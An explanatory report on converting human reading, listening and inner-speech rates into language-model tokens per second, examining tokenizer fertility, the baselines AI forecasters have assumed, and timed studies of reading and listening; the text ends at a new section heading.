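# Human thinking, reading and writing speeds in language-model tokens

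## Tokens, words and how a speedup ratio is calculated

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, reads and writes text in tokens, which are short strings of characters that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Its speed is therefore measured in tokens per second. Human speed is measured in words per minute, whether the person is reading, talking, typing or (as far as anyone can measure it) thinking in words. A claim that an AI system thinks ten or fifty times faster than a person is usually based on converting both speeds to the same units and dividing one by the other.

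The result of that division is the speedup ratio:

speedup ratio = model's tokens per second ÷ human's tokens per second

The denominator of the speedup ratio is the human baseline. People don't produce tokens, so calculating the baseline means choosing a human activity, finding its rate in words and converting that rate to tokens. The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are harder to get right, and the result can easily be wrong by half even apart from the choice of activity.

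### How a tokenizer splits a sentence

A tokenizer is a program that cuts text into tokens. It works from a fixed vocabulary of strings, which developers usually build with byte-pair encoding. This method starts from single bytes, merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text into a new unit, and repeats until the vocabulary is as large as the developers want. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words stay in pieces. Vocabularies have grown over the years. *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) compares seven tokenizers, from OpenAI's for GPT-2 (2019), with 50,257 entries, to Google's for Gemma 3 (2025), with 262,145.

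*The difference between tokens and words* (Cook, 2025) uses the sentence "Chuck Mangione plays the flugelhorn." as an example. The common name "Chuck" is one token, while "Mangione" is two ("Mang" and "ione") and "flugelhorn" is four ("fl", "ug", "el" and "horn"). The full stop is also a token. The word "trumpet" would be only one token. Spaces and capitals also affect the tokens, and the tokenizer usually attaches a space to the word after it. Cook gives the example of " world" in mid-sentence and "World" at the start of a sentence, which are different vocabulary entries with different ID numbers.

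Any conversion rate between tokens and words is an average over some body of text. OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* puts a token at roughly four characters, or three-quarters of an English word. That is 4/3 tokens per word, which this report uses by default. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives a range of 60 to 80 English words per 100 tokens, or 1.25 to 1.67 tokens per word.

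### From words per minute to tokens per second

The conversion is:

tokens per second = words per minute × tokens per word ÷ 60

A common estimate is that adults read English silently at 238 words per minute. At 4/3 tokens per word, that is 238 × 4/3 ÷ 60, or about 5.3 tokens per second. At 2 tokens per word, the same reading speed is about 7.9 tokens per second.

If a model writes 100 tokens per second (a round number for illustration), its speedup ratio over that reader is 19 with the lower baseline and 13 with the higher one. The ratio falls by about a third only because the assumed number of tokens per word changes, since the model and the reader work at the same speeds in both cases. A useful ratio therefore needs a tokens-per-word figure measured on real text.

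### How many tokens a word takes

Researchers call the average number of tokens per word a tokenizer's "fertility". Several groups measured it for English in 2026 and got similar results. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, ran GPT-5's tokenizer over a standard set of professionally translated sentences and got 1.22 tokens per word. Gubler got 1.3 by running the tokenizer of gpt-oss, an open-weight model OpenAI released in 2025, over two megabytes of web text. Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026), in *Language Equality has a Price*, counted tokens in Wikipedia text for nine recent models and found about 1.4 tokens per word for almost all of them.

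GPT-5 and gpt-oss share the same vocabulary for ordinary text, as Somide points out, so the gap between 1.22 and 1.3 tokens per word must come from the choice of text and the rule for counting words, not the tokenizer. Gubler counts each string of characters between spaces as a word, while Somide uses the Unicode standard's rules for word boundaries. The disagreement is small in practice. Someone reading 238 words per minute reads 4.8 tokens per second at 1.22 tokens per word and 5.6 at 1.4, with the 4/3 default in between. Register also seems to matter little. *Beyond Fertility* (2025) compared formal and informal text across several tokenizers and found English strikingly consistent between the two. Gubler found that modern tokenizers fit less than 10% more English text into a token than GPT-2's did in 2019, because GPT-2's vocabulary was already an English one.

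Other languages are another matter.

| Text | Tokenizer | Tokens per word | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, translated sentences | GPT-5 | 1.22 | Somide |
| English, web pages | gpt-oss | 1.3 | Gubler |
| English, Wikipedia | almost all of nine recent models | about 1.4 | Hakimov and colleagues |
| French, web pages | gpt-oss | 1.5 | Gubler |
| German, web pages | gpt-oss | 1.7 | Gubler |
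| Swahili, translated sentences | GPT-5 | 1.87 | Somide |
| Finnish, Hungarian, Greek, Maltese and others, Wikipedia | most of nine recent models | 2.6–3.1 | Hakimov and colleagues |
| Amharic, translated sentences | GPT-5 | 8.97 | Somide |
| Bambara in the N'Ko script, translated sentences | GPT-5 | 10.86 | Somide |

The main reason is the text developers use to build the vocabulary. A language with little text on the web gets few entries, so the tokenizer splits its words into fragments, sometimes into single bytes. Better vocabularies help a great deal. Amharic needs about 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English with Gemma 4's tokenizer, compared with 7.4 times as many with GPT-5's. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a tokenizer made for Indian languages that cuts the average for eight of them from 3.55 tokens per word to 2.18. At the same number of tokens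 per second, a model would write 63% more words with that tokenizer.

Comparing languages in the table requires caution because the amount of content in a "word" varies. Finnish and Zulu pack into one long word what English spreads over several, and Gubler warns that comparisons across languages are unreliable for similar reasons. A speedup ratio therefore needs a reading or speaking rate and a tokens-per-word figure from the same language. Multiplying an English reader's 238 words per minute by Amharic's 8.97 tokens per word would give a baseline of 36 tokens per second, which matches neither English nor Amharic readers. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, but the calculation works if both figures use characters instead. The tokenizer of the Chinese model Kimi K2 needs about 0.67 tokens per character, which can be multiplied by a human rate in characters per minute.

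Words are even harder to count in code and mathematics. It isn't clear whether a line such as `x=foo(i+1)` is one word or six, so Gubler compares programming languages only by bytes per token. On that measure, the tokenizers of three recent models, Llama 3.1, Kimi K2 and gpt-oss, are nearly identical, and GPT-2's is 29 to 51% behind. A better human baseline for code avoids words and divides a programmer's characters per second by the tokenizer's characters per token. None of these comparisons covers mathematical notation. The figure of 2 tokens per word used above wasn't measured, and is best treated as a rough allowance for English with many symbols and rare terms.

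### When the tokenizer changes and the text does not

Until recently, one could assume that English text had about 1.2 to 1.4 tokens per word. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with a new tokenizer that breaks text into smaller pieces. The company said in its announcement that the same input could produce 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before, depending on the content.

Most independent counts are at or above the upper end of that range. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, ran the model's own system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) through both tokenizers and got 5,039 tokens with the older one and 7,335 with the newer one, or 1.46 times as many. For a 30-page PDF that was mostly text, the ratio was only 1.08. A summary of another user's test on the developer site daily.dev, which is weaker evidence,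 gives a ratio of 1.29 to 1.47 for English and code and almost no change for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The next version, Opus 4.8, still uses many more tokens than other companies' models. Hakimov and colleagues found that it uses about 50% more tokens per word than the median model, averaged over the 24 official languages of the European Union. The excess ranges from 11% in Bulgarian to 92% in German.

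Two models that each write 60 English words per second can have different speedup ratios if their tokenizers differ. If one has an ordinary tokenizer, at 4/3 tokens per word, it produces 80 tokens per second. If the other's tokenizer makes 1.46 times as many tokens from the same text, it produces 117. Dividing these rates by the reader's 5.3 tokens per second gives speedup ratios of 15 and 22.

The error is in the denominator. The second model's tokens are smaller, so the human baseline should use more of them per word, about 1.95. The reader's rate is then 7.7 tokens per second, and the ratio is 15 again. If the baseline uses the tokens per word of the model being compared, the tokenizer cancels out and the ratio compares speeds in words. A single default for all models is convenient, but it overstates the speedup of any model with a fine-grained tokenizer. For English text on the newer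 Claude models, 2 tokens per word may be a better guess than 4/3.

### Which of a model's speeds goes on top

A model handles a request in two stages that run at very different speeds. In the first, called prefill, it processes the prompt. All the prompt's tokens already exist, so the hardware can work on many of them at once. In the second, generation, the model writes its output one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. A user experiences prefill as the pause before the first word appears, and generation as the pace at which the rest follows. Somide notes that a higher token count slows both stages, but slows generation most, since its duration grows in direct proportion to the number of output tokens.

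For a model, "tokens per second" usually means generation speed, as it does here. The most convenient human figure is reading speed, so the usual speedup ratio divides a model's generation speed by a person's reading speed. This may be reasonable if reading is the closest measurable equivalent to following a train of thought. The ratio does not compare two reading speeds, though, because the model's counterpart to reading is prefill. A ratio of prefill speed to human reading speed would be much larger.

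Much of what a recent model generates never reaches the user. Reasoning models write out intermediate work before they answer, and OpenAI explains that it counts and bills these reasoning tokens as output even though they don't appear in the visible answer. Suppose a model writes 2,700 reasoning tokens and then a 300-token answer, at a steady 100 tokens per second. The job takes 30 seconds after prefill. The model generates tokens at 19 times the reader's baseline, but it delivers finished text at only 10 tokens per second, less than twice the baseline. Both rates are correct, but each needs to be compared with a human rate that measures the same thing. A person who writes a page also does a good deal of thinking that never reaches the paper, so timing only the finished words gives a slow rate for people too.

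Total throughput is the combined speed of all the requests a data centre is serving at once, and its operator may well quote this figure. Two hundred streams at 100 tokens per second add up to 20,000 tokens per second, about 3,800 times the reader's baseline, but each stream still runs at only 100. Because total throughput measures work done in parallel, the fair human comparison would be a roomful of people. A claim about how fast an AI system thinks should use the speed of one stream, where tokens are generated one after another.

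### The denominator

Once those choices are made, the numerator is one stream's generation speed in tokens of known size, which anyone with access to the model can check by timing it. The denominator still has to be chosen from many human rates, and halving it doubles the ratio. People read, listen, speak, type, compose new prose and talk silently to themselves, and a researcher produces some number of finished words in a working day. The same formula converts each of these rates into tokens per second, and they differ from one another by far more than any two tokenizers do on English.

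## The human speeds that AI forecasters have assumed

Anyone who forecasts how fast AI systems will think, or how many human workers they will be worth, has to choose a human baseline. Four forecasts from 2023 to 2025 put human thinking at between 100 and 800 tokens per minute. A model that writes 100 tokens per second is 60 times as fast as a person thinking at the lowest of these rates, and 7.5 times as fast as one thinking at the highest.

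### Thinking speed estimated from reading, listening and inner speech

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, explained his choice in the most detail. For his 2023 forecast of what language models would be like in 2030, he compared five human rates to decide what "human speed" should mean. Three came from the psychologists Rayner and Clifton, who wrote in 2009 that skilled readers typically read 250 to 350 words per minute and that people speak at 120 to 200. Steinhardt took 300 for reading and 160 for speaking. He put listening at about 400, because people can follow recordings at twice the normal speed or more. The other two came from a 1990 study by Korba of inner speech (silently talking to oneself): 380 words per minute for its condensed, fragmentary form, and about 4,200 for the same thoughts expanded into full sentences.

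At 4/3 tokens per word, the five rates are 3.6 tokens per second for speaking, 6.7 for reading, 8.4 for condensed inner speech, 8.9 for listening and 93 for expanded inner speech. Steinhardt chose 380 words per minute because most of his numbers fell between 300 and 400. He converted this to tokens and rounded to 500 per minute, or 8.3 per second.

The agreement between the rates is weaker than it looks. Only three of the five are in the cluster, and the listening rate is there partly because of how Steinhardt calculated it. Two to three times 160 words per minute is 320 to 480, and this is the fastest speech people can follow, not their normal listening speed. Reading also falls outside the cluster if its rate is 238 words per minute, the common estimate used earlier, instead of 300. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that people think at this speed, since reading and listening are both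 ways of taking in someone else's words. Steinhardt relied on the clustering alone, though one could argue that comprehension limits both rates and is a kind of thinking.

He also had to set aside the figure of 4,200 words per minute, which counts each fragment of inner speech as the whole sentence it stands for. With that figure, the human baseline would be 93 tokens per second, and a model writing 100 tokens per second would be barely faster than a person. This choice alone changes the speedup ratio by a factor of 11.

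Steinhardt warned that his comparison was inexact. A language model writes while it thinks, and a person would produce some of what it writes, such as code or an argument with references, much more slowly than 380 words per minute. The ratio understates the model's advantage on such work. Models are wordy, though, so each word contributes less than a word of human thought. He thought developers might train models to be less wordy, but perhaps not enough to make them as concise as condensed inner speech.

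Finally, he suspected that 3/2 or even 2 tokens per word would be more realistic than 4/3, which would raise his baseline to 9.5 or 12.7 tokens per second. The counts from 2026 support 4/3 for most models, but his higher guess suits the newest Claude models.

With this baseline, Steinhardt judged that GPT-4 was about as fast as a person in April 2023. His median forecast for 2030 was five times human speed, or about 42 tokens per second, and the middle half of his probability distribution ran from 0.5 to 20 times. He advised picturing such a system as a "sped-up worker" rather than a sped-up human, because it would fail at some things people find easy and do well at others they find hard.

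Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, used the same 380 words per minute in October 2025 to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run. It chose a thinking speed on the grounds that people think far more than they speak or write, so a count of spoken or written words would probably be too low. Over an eight-hour day, 380 words per minute comes to about 240,000 tokens. That total is right only if the worker thinks in words, at full speed, for all eight hours. This is a much stronger assumption than the rate itself, because a person may think at that rate for a minute but not throughout a day that includes meetings, waiting and studying diagrams.

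### Aschenbrenner's estimate from introspection

In *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay on the coming decade of AI, Aschenbrenner (2024) assumed that people think at 100 tokens per minute. This is 1.7 tokens per second, a fifth of Steinhardt's figure. He called it an order-of-magnitude estimate and supported it only by asking readers to consider their own internal monologue.

Aschenbrenner's 100 tokens per minute is oddly slow for inner speech, since few people would say that they talk to themselves more slowly than they talk to others. At 4/3 tokens per word, it is 75 words per minute, less than half the speed at which Steinhardt assumed people talk. Elsewhere in the essay, Aschenbrenner tells the reader to think of each GPT-4 token as one word of internal monologue. That would make it 100 words per minute, still below the bottom of Rayner and Clifton's range for speech.

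Aschenbrenner's 100 tokens per minute is easier to defend as an average over working time, including pauses and wordless stretches, which is how he uses it. His table converts the length of a model's chain of thought into the time he would need for the same work, at 40 hours a week. Thousands of tokens correspond to half an hour, tens of thousands to half a workday, hundreds of thousands to a workweek, and millions to several months. At his rate, one million tokens takes 167 hours, or about a month of work. At Steinhardt's 500 tokens per minute, it takes 33 hours, which is less than a week. A prediction that models will soon do "a month of thinking" on a problem therefore implies five times as many tokens at Steinhardt's rate as at Aschenbrenner's.

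Steinhardt and Aschenbrenner also described GPT-4's speed differently. Steinhardt timed the model at 493 tokens per minute shortly after its release and called that human speed. Aschenbrenner gave its speed on release as an example of about five times human speed. Each description is correct by its author's own baseline. Aschenbrenner also imagines automated researchers working at 100 times human speed. That is about 167 tokens per second, or 20 times human speed by Steinhardt's baseline.

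### Speedup ratios published before the rate

Some forecasts imply a human thinking speed rather than stating it. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within about three years. Dean (2025), in a supplement called *Compute Forecast*, estimated how fast those systems would run. Its summary projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking at 50 times human speed, or 500 words per second. These figures imply that a person thinks at 10 words per second. This equals 600 words per minute, or 13.3 tokens per second, which is 60% above Steinhardt's baseline and eight times Aschenbrenner's.

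The rest of the supplement doesn't quite fit this. In Dean's table, the systems' average speed rises from 230 tokens per second in the first quarter of 2027 to 290, 360 and 430 in the next three. At 10 words per second for a person, the final speed is 32 times human, and 50 times would require 667 tokens per second. The average speed through 2027 is given in the text as around 20 times human thinking speed, which roughly agrees with the table's mean of 328 tokens per second, or 25 times the baseline.

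Perhaps the summary uses "words" where Dean meant "tokens". A baseline of 10 tokens per second would make the final speed 43 times human, closer to the published 50, but it would also raise the average for the year to 33 times, further from the published 20. No baseline can produce both published ratios, because changing the baseline scales both equally, and 50 is 2.5 times 20 while the table's final speed is only 1.3 times its average. The number of copies also differs, since the table lists 600,000 in the last quarter and the summary lists a million. The two may come from different versions of the calculation. Either way, the baseline is between 10 and 13.3 tokens per second, and the "50x" is the least reliable of the published numbers.

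In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a "powerful AI" that can "absorb information and generate actions at roughly 10x-100x human speed". A single ratio can only be loose here, because it covers both prefill (absorbing information) and generation (acting), and people also read and work at different rates.

If the range of ten to a hundred times human speed refers to generation, whether a model falls inside it depends largely on the baseline. The range is 17 to 167 tokens per second on Aschenbrenner's baseline, 83 to 833 on Steinhardt's and 133 to 1,333 on Dean's. A model that writes 100 tokens per second is within the range on the first two baselines and below it on the third. The highest baseline is eight times the lowest, a gap nearly as wide as the tenfold range itself.

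In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei repeated the definition and then, in one sentence, asked the reader to imagine that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than humans, and that a country of them would therefore take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. Hundreds is above the range in the definition, and ten is at the bottom of it. The lower figure may allow for time spent waiting, because the definition includes a warning that the physical world or other software could slow the systems down. If so, the ten is a ratio of work done and the hundreds is a ratio of raw speed, and only raw speed can be compared with tokens per second.

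### A baseline from the tokens a model needs

The figure of 240,000 tokens a day assumes that one token of human thought is worth one token from GPT-5. Epoch AI wasn't satisfied with that, so it made a second estimate from tests by METR, an organisation that measures AI systems on software tasks of known length. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 typically uses between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes people about an hour, which makes 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day.

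This quantifies Steinhardt's point about wordiness. If a person thinks 240,000 tokens a day, GPT-5 needs between 3 and 33 tokens to do what a person does with one. As a human baseline, the second estimate is 28 to 278 tokens per second, which is faster than anyone thinks in words. It is the rate at which GPT-5 would have to write to finish the task in the same hour, so it reflects the model's wordiness as much as human speed.

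If GPT-5 generated all those tokens in one stream at 100 per second, it would finish the hour's work in 17 minutes at the low end of the range and 2.8 hours at the high end. So a model that is 12 times as fast as a person on Steinhardt's baseline could take longer than a person to do the actual job.

Software tasks may be a hard case for the model, though. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens for translation than a person's thinking time would suggest, and therefore gave weight to both estimates. The second estimate also goes out of date with each new model, because a model that solves the same problem in half the tokens would halve this baseline even if people hadn't changed.

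The table converts each baseline to tokens per second. The last column divides 19 trillion tokens, Epoch AI's median estimate of OpenAI's daily output in 2025, by the number of tokens one person would process in eight hours at that speed.

| Forecaster | What the rate stands for | Figure as published | Tokens per second | Workers equal to 19 trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Internal monologue | 100 tokens per minute | 1.7 | 400 million |
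| Steinhardt | Thinking, judged from inner speech, reading and listening | 380 words or 500 tokens per minute | 8.3 | 80 million |
| Epoch AI, first estimate | Thinking, for a whole working day | 240,000 tokens per day | 8.3 | 80 million |
| Dean | Thinking | 10 words per second (from 500 words per second at 50 times human speed) | 13.3 | 50 million |
| Epoch AI, second estimate | GPT-5's tokens for an hour of human work | 100,000 to 1 million tokens per hour | 28–278 | 2.4–24 million |

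### From tokens to numbers of workers

Forecasters use the same baselines to estimate how many workers a company's computing power is equivalent to. They divide the company's total token throughput by the number of tokens one person thinks in the same time, so halving the baseline doubles the estimate.

Steinhardt's calculation for GPT-3, a model from 2020, is the simplest example. OpenAI used about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train it. A forward pass, one run of the model to produce one token, takes about 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations. The number of operations used in training is therefore enough for about 9 × 10¹¹ forward passes. At 500 tokens per minute, this is 1.8 billion minutes of human thought, or about 3,400 years. At Aschenbrenner's 100 tokens per minute, it is 9 billion minutes, or about 17,000 years. At Dean's 10 words per second, it is 2,100 years.

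These are years of thinking around the clock, which no human does. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year needs more than four years to work as many hours as one of these years contains, so Steinhardt's 3,400 years are about 15,000 working years. Counting only working hours changes the answer nearly as much as switching between his baseline and Aschenbrenner's.

Steinhardt forecast that in 2030 the computing power behind a leading model would be enough for 1.8 million such years, with a range of 400,000 to 10 million. He based the range on uncertainty about training budgets and the supply of data, and kept the human rate fixed at 500 tokens per minute. Aschenbrenner's lower rate would raise the central estimate to 9 million, close to the top of the range, without any change to the assumptions about AI.

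Aschenbrenner did a similar calculation for 2027. He assumed tens of millions of AI chips at a dollar an hour each, and used the price of GPT-4 Turbo to estimate that a dollar buys about 33,000 tokens, for a total of roughly a trillion tokens an hour. He assumed that a person thinks at 100 tokens per minute, or 6,000 an hour, which gave him about 200 million human-equivalents (the division gives 167 million). He then set half the chips aside for experiments, leaving 100 million automated researchers. With Steinhardt's baseline, a trillion tokens an hour equals 33 million human-equivalents, or 17 million after the same deduction.

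Aschenbrenner said that the exact numbers don't matter much beyond showing that the idea is plausible. That is fair for his argument, because he was comparing the automated workforce with the few hundred researchers at a leading AI company, and 17 million would also be an enormous increase.

His next step seems to count speed twice. He used Steinhardt's rule that an operator can replace k³ parallel copies of a model with one copy that runs k² times as fast. With k at about 5, he turned 100 million researchers at 5 times human speed into about 1 million at 100 times. But the 100 million were human-equivalents, and a copy that runs at 5 times human speed already counts as five of those. The same chips would run only 20 million such copies, so the trade would leave about 160,000 fast researchers, not 1 million.

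Epoch AI asked whether there were enough AI workers to drive explosive economic growth, and the choice of baseline could change the answer. Epoch combined its two estimates into a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It noted that 7 million is small compared with the world's workforce, even if AI could fully replace people. Aschenbrenner's baseline would give about 400 million workers, nearly 60 times the median and above the top of the interval.

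Epoch AI also described an older method that doesn't require a human rate in words or tokens. It divides the computing power a company uses to run its models by an estimate of the computing power of a human brain. For OpenAI, this gives only about 100,000 workers. The brain's computing power is even harder to measure than a human token rate, and Epoch AI calls both methods highly uncertain.

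## Timed tests of reading and listening

Reading speed is easier to measure than most human rates. A researcher times people reading a text of known length and usually asks a few questions afterwards to check that they understood it. In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2019) pooled 190 such studies from 1901 to 2019, with 18,573 readers in total. The average silent reading speed was 238 words per minute, which is the source of the 5.3 tokens per second in the earlier examples.

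### How solid the averages are

Brysbaert kept only studies in which adults aged 17 to 60 silently read ordinary text in their native language, for comprehension or for fun, with the whole text in view. Most of the tests lasted a minute or two. People read no faster on average in short tests than in long ones, though the results of short tests varied more. The average is 238 words per minute if every study counts equally and 242 if larger studies count for more.

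Differences between people matter more. Most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words per minute, or 3.9 to 6.7 tokens per second, so a model's speedup can be 1.7 times as large over a slow but competent reader as over a fast one. Nearly all the participants were university students, who may read faster than most people. In one study that tested both groups, students averaged 248 words per minute and a sample from the wider community averaged 218.

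Two other averages often appear beside the 238. The figure for fiction is 260 words per minute, or 5.8 tokens per second, but it is based on much less evidence. Brysbaert found no suitable study of people reading novels for pleasure, so he asked 48 regular readers to time themselves on the next book on their reading list. Only 17 of the books were in English, and the 95% confidence interval, 235 to 285, includes 238. The figure for reading aloud is 183 words per minute, or 4.1 tokens per second, from 77 studies in languages that use the Latin alphabet. For English alone it is 190.

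All of these are below the 300 words per minute that Steinhardt assumed, a figure psychologists had repeated for decades. Brysbaert traced one influential source of that figure to a table of ten readers, apparently undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Larger samples from the same period gave 190 to 265 words per minute.

Even 238 words per minute may be too high for reading over a whole day, because people concentrate when they know someone is timing them. In one experiment, students observed in a laboratory took 34 minutes to read a psychology chapter, while those who read it at home reported taking 69. The two groups did equally well on a quiz, although the home readers took it later. When researchers interrupted people reading test passages to ask what they were thinking about, the readers' minds had wandered in 36 to 42% of the sentences.

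### What limits reading speed

A reader's eyes move along a line of print in jumps, stopping for about a quarter of a second each time to take in a few letters. At four stops a second, seven letters per stop and six characters per word (with the space), a person could read 280 words per minute, or 6.2 tokens per second. This is close to the measured rates, which suggests that the eyes limit reading speed.

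Experimenters can test this by flashing the words one after another in the same place, so that the eyes don't have to move. In one experiment with paragraphs of about 100 words, six of nine people could still answer most questions about the text at 1,652 words per minute (37 tokens per second), the fastest speed the equipment allowed. But when another group read the first chapter of an Orwell novel this way for more than 20 minutes, with a button to pause the text, they averaged only 200 words per minute and understood less than people who read the chapter from a book.

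So eye movements limit reading speed in short bursts, but over a chapter the limit seems to be how quickly people recognise words and fit them together. Comparisons of fast and slow readers support this, because fast readers are quicker at matching words, letters and pictures by name or meaning but no quicker at telling whether two meaningless shapes are identical.

Speed-reading courses promise to remove these limits without loss of understanding. Rayner, Schotter and colleagues (2016) reviewed the research in *So Much to Read, So Little Time* and found a trade-off between speed and accuracy. As Brysbaert summarises their argument, nobody can read faster than 1,000 words per minute, or 22 tokens per second, without severe loss of understanding.

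People can get through text faster than that by skipping most of it. Brysbaert jokes that anyone who spends 50 seconds on his 196-word abstract has "read" a 35,000-word article at 42,000 words per minute. As a human baseline, that would be 930 tokens per second, but nearly all of those tokens come from words the reader never saw.

### Difficult text and studying

Researchers mostly read papers, proofs and code, which are harder than the passages in a reading test. Part of the slowdown comes from longer words, and Brysbaert gives a formula for English that allows for them:

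expected words per minute = 238 × 4.6 ÷ average word length in letters

His own article averages 5.1 letters per word, so the formula predicts 215 words per minute, or 4.8 tokens per second at 4/3 tokens per word. Longer words tend to contain more tokens, though, so using 4/3 for every text exaggerates the slowdown in tokens per second. In a 1978 experiment, people read easy passages at 262 words per minute and difficult ones at 182. At 4/3 tokens per word, their speed falls from 5.8 tokens per second to 4.0. If we use OpenAI's rule of four characters per token and count spaces, it falls only from 5.7 to 4.9. The four-character rule is rough, since many common long words are single tokens, but it suggests that reading speed varies less in tokens than in words.

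Word length only approximates difficulty. It doesn't account for the time a reader spends checking whether one line of a proof follows from the last, and the formula isn't meaningful for source code. The nearest evidence for such reading in Brysbaert's review comes from students who had to learn what a text said, not just follow it.

| What the students did | Words per minute | Tokens per second |
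|---|---|---|
| Studied passages from an introductory biology textbook | 171 | 3.8 |
| Studied expository texts of 1,500 words | 150 | 3.3 |
| Read psychology texts as carefully as possible | 122 | 2.7 |
| Read psychology texts carefully while taking notes | 104 | 2.3 |
| Studied texts similar to ones they read at 189 words per minute | 54 | 1.2 |
| Studied textbook chapters on physiology and pharmacokinetics at home | 39 | 0.9 |

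The highest of these rates is more than four times the lowest, partly because the students had different instructions and different amounts of freedom to stop and do something else. The students who studied at 54 words per minute provide the best-controlled comparison, because they also read matched texts without having to learn them, and did so 3.5 times as fast.

Eye-tracking shows that students who are studying spend most of the extra time going back to earlier passages, rereading them and relating them to one another, while each stop of the eyes takes about as long as before. This is closer to thinking about a text than to taking it in. The rate also counts each word of the text once, even if the student reads it three times. A researcher working through a difficult paper probably does much the same, so 1 to 3 tokens per second is a better guess for that kind of reading than 5.3. It is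 still a guess, because students learning a textbook have a different aim from an expert looking for a mistake.

### Listening to speeded-up speech

Narrators record audiobooks at about 140 to 180 words per minute, or 3.1 to 4.0 tokens per second, but listeners can follow faster speech. To find out how much faster, experimenters speed up a recording without raising its pitch and test what people understand.

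The psychologist Ronald Carver presented 100-word passages at speeds from about 80 to 500 words per minute, to some people as speech and to others as text. As speed rose, people understood less of each passage, but the number of ideas they understood per minute increased until it peaked at 300 words per minute, or 6.7 tokens per second. The peak was at the same speed for listening and reading.

Most other results are lower. An earlier review concluded that comprehension declines slowly up to about 275 words per minute and faster after that, while one experiment found that the best speed for listening was only 200. The effect also depends on the material, since listeners coped well with short pieces of dialogue at nearly twice the normal speed but understood less of a formal lecture as soon as the experimenters sped it up at all.

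Brysbaert concluded that healthy young adults can follow speech at 260 words per minute, which is about as fast as they read. *A Lingering Question Addressed* compared reading and listening rates directly and found them highly similar. A listening limit of 260 to 275 words per minute would be 5.8 to 6.1 tokens per second, about a third below the 8.9 that Steinhardt used.

Studies of faster playback give little support to the higher figure. For *Measuring naturalistic speech comprehension in real time*, Ergin, Kries and colleagues (2026) sped up an audiobook to make recordings of graded difficulty. They treated the original, at 196 words per minute, as easy and the double-speed version, at 389, as already somewhat challenging. In *Effects of Playback Speed on Eye Movement Behavior During News Viewing*, people who watched news videos at normal speed rated their comprehension at 8.6 out of 10,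 while those who watched at double speed rated theirs at 6.1. Self-ratings are weaker evidence than test scores, but a difference that large makes it hard to treat double speed as a normal rate of understanding.

Some blind people can follow much faster speech. *Ultra-fast speech comprehension in blind subjects engages primary visual cortex* describes a brain-imaging experiment with sentences played at 16 syllables per second, compared with 4 to 6 in normal speech. Each recording lasted less than four seconds, so, like the flashed paragraphs, these tests don't measure the speed a listener could sustain for an hour.

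### Whether following language is a kind of thinking

The agreement between reading and listening is the best argument for using either as a baseline for thought. Eyes and ears work very differently, so if reading and listening both reach their limit at about 250 words per minute, the bottleneck is probably in a process they share. Brysbaert offers two explanations. Readers may have to turn print into sound before they can understand it, in which case the limits of listening also apply to reading. Or readers and listeners may both have to turn words into an abstract form that the mind can store, and the speed of that step sets the limit.

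The rate of 5 or 6 tokens per second is even roughly a thinking speed only if the second explanation is correct, which would mean that people can't form ideas from language any faster, however the words reach them. The evidence doesn't show which explanation is correct.

Even on the second explanation, a reader is following someone else's argument, and can read in ten minutes a proof that took a year to write. A model that generates reasoning tokens also has to find the argument. Reading corresponds to prefill, so dividing generation speed by reading speed compares the model's speed at a harder task with the person's speed at an easier one. This probably understates the model's advantage on work that requires new ideas. The ratio is easier to interpret as comparing how fast a model writes an argument with how fast a person can follow it.

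### Reading speed as a target for chatbots

Chatbots stream their answers, showing each piece of text as the model produces it, and the engineers who run them use reading speed to work out how fast the text has to appear. *Andes* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that users read 4.8 tokens per second and listen to 3.3, at 1.3 tokens per word. *DiSCo* (2025), which cites Brysbaert, uses 4 to 5 tokens per second for readers aged 25 to 44.

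Liu and colleagues built a score for the user's experience around this rate. They start from an ideal timeline, on which the first token arrives promptly and the user reads the rest at a steady pace without waiting. The score is:

quality of experience = 1 − S_delay ÷ S_whole

S_delay is the sum, over all tokens, of the time when the user actually reads each token minus the time when they would ideally have read it. S_whole is the same sum, but with each actual time replaced by the time when the user reads the last token. Using S_whole keeps the score between 0 and 1 and makes an early delay count for less as the answer gets longer.

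Suppose a user reads 5 tokens per second and the answer has 100 tokens. If every token arrives five seconds late, S_delay is 500 and S_whole is 1,490, so the score is 0.66. If the answer starts on time, the score is 1 whether the model writes 5 tokens per second or 500, because the user can't read any faster.

A server that generates text faster than people read therefore has spare capacity. When Liu and colleagues replayed an hour of real chatbot traffic through a standard serving program, it delivered 11.2 tokens per second to users who had waited an average of 10.4 seconds for the first token. Their system pauses requests that are ahead of the reader and works on others. At 11 tokens per second, a request needs the processor for only one second in every 2.3 to keep up with the reader, so in the ideal case the same hardware could serve 2.3 times as many people at once. A buffer on the user's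 device releases the text at reading pace. *Eloquent* (2024) reports that Google's Bard chatbot also did this.

*TokenFlow* (2025) assigns each user a fixed reading speed and penalises gaps in the text stream. *Streaming, Fast and Slow* (2025) proposes varying the streaming pace with the mental effort the text demands, which fits the evidence that people slow down for difficult passages.

Comparing a model's output speed with these reading and listening speeds shows whether it keeps someone waiting, not how fast it reasons. The difference is clearest for reasoning tokens, which the user doesn't read. A model that wrote 2,700 of them at 4.8 per second would take more than nine minutes to start its answer, and would then stream the answer at a comfortable speed.

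## Timed tests of speaking, typing and composing

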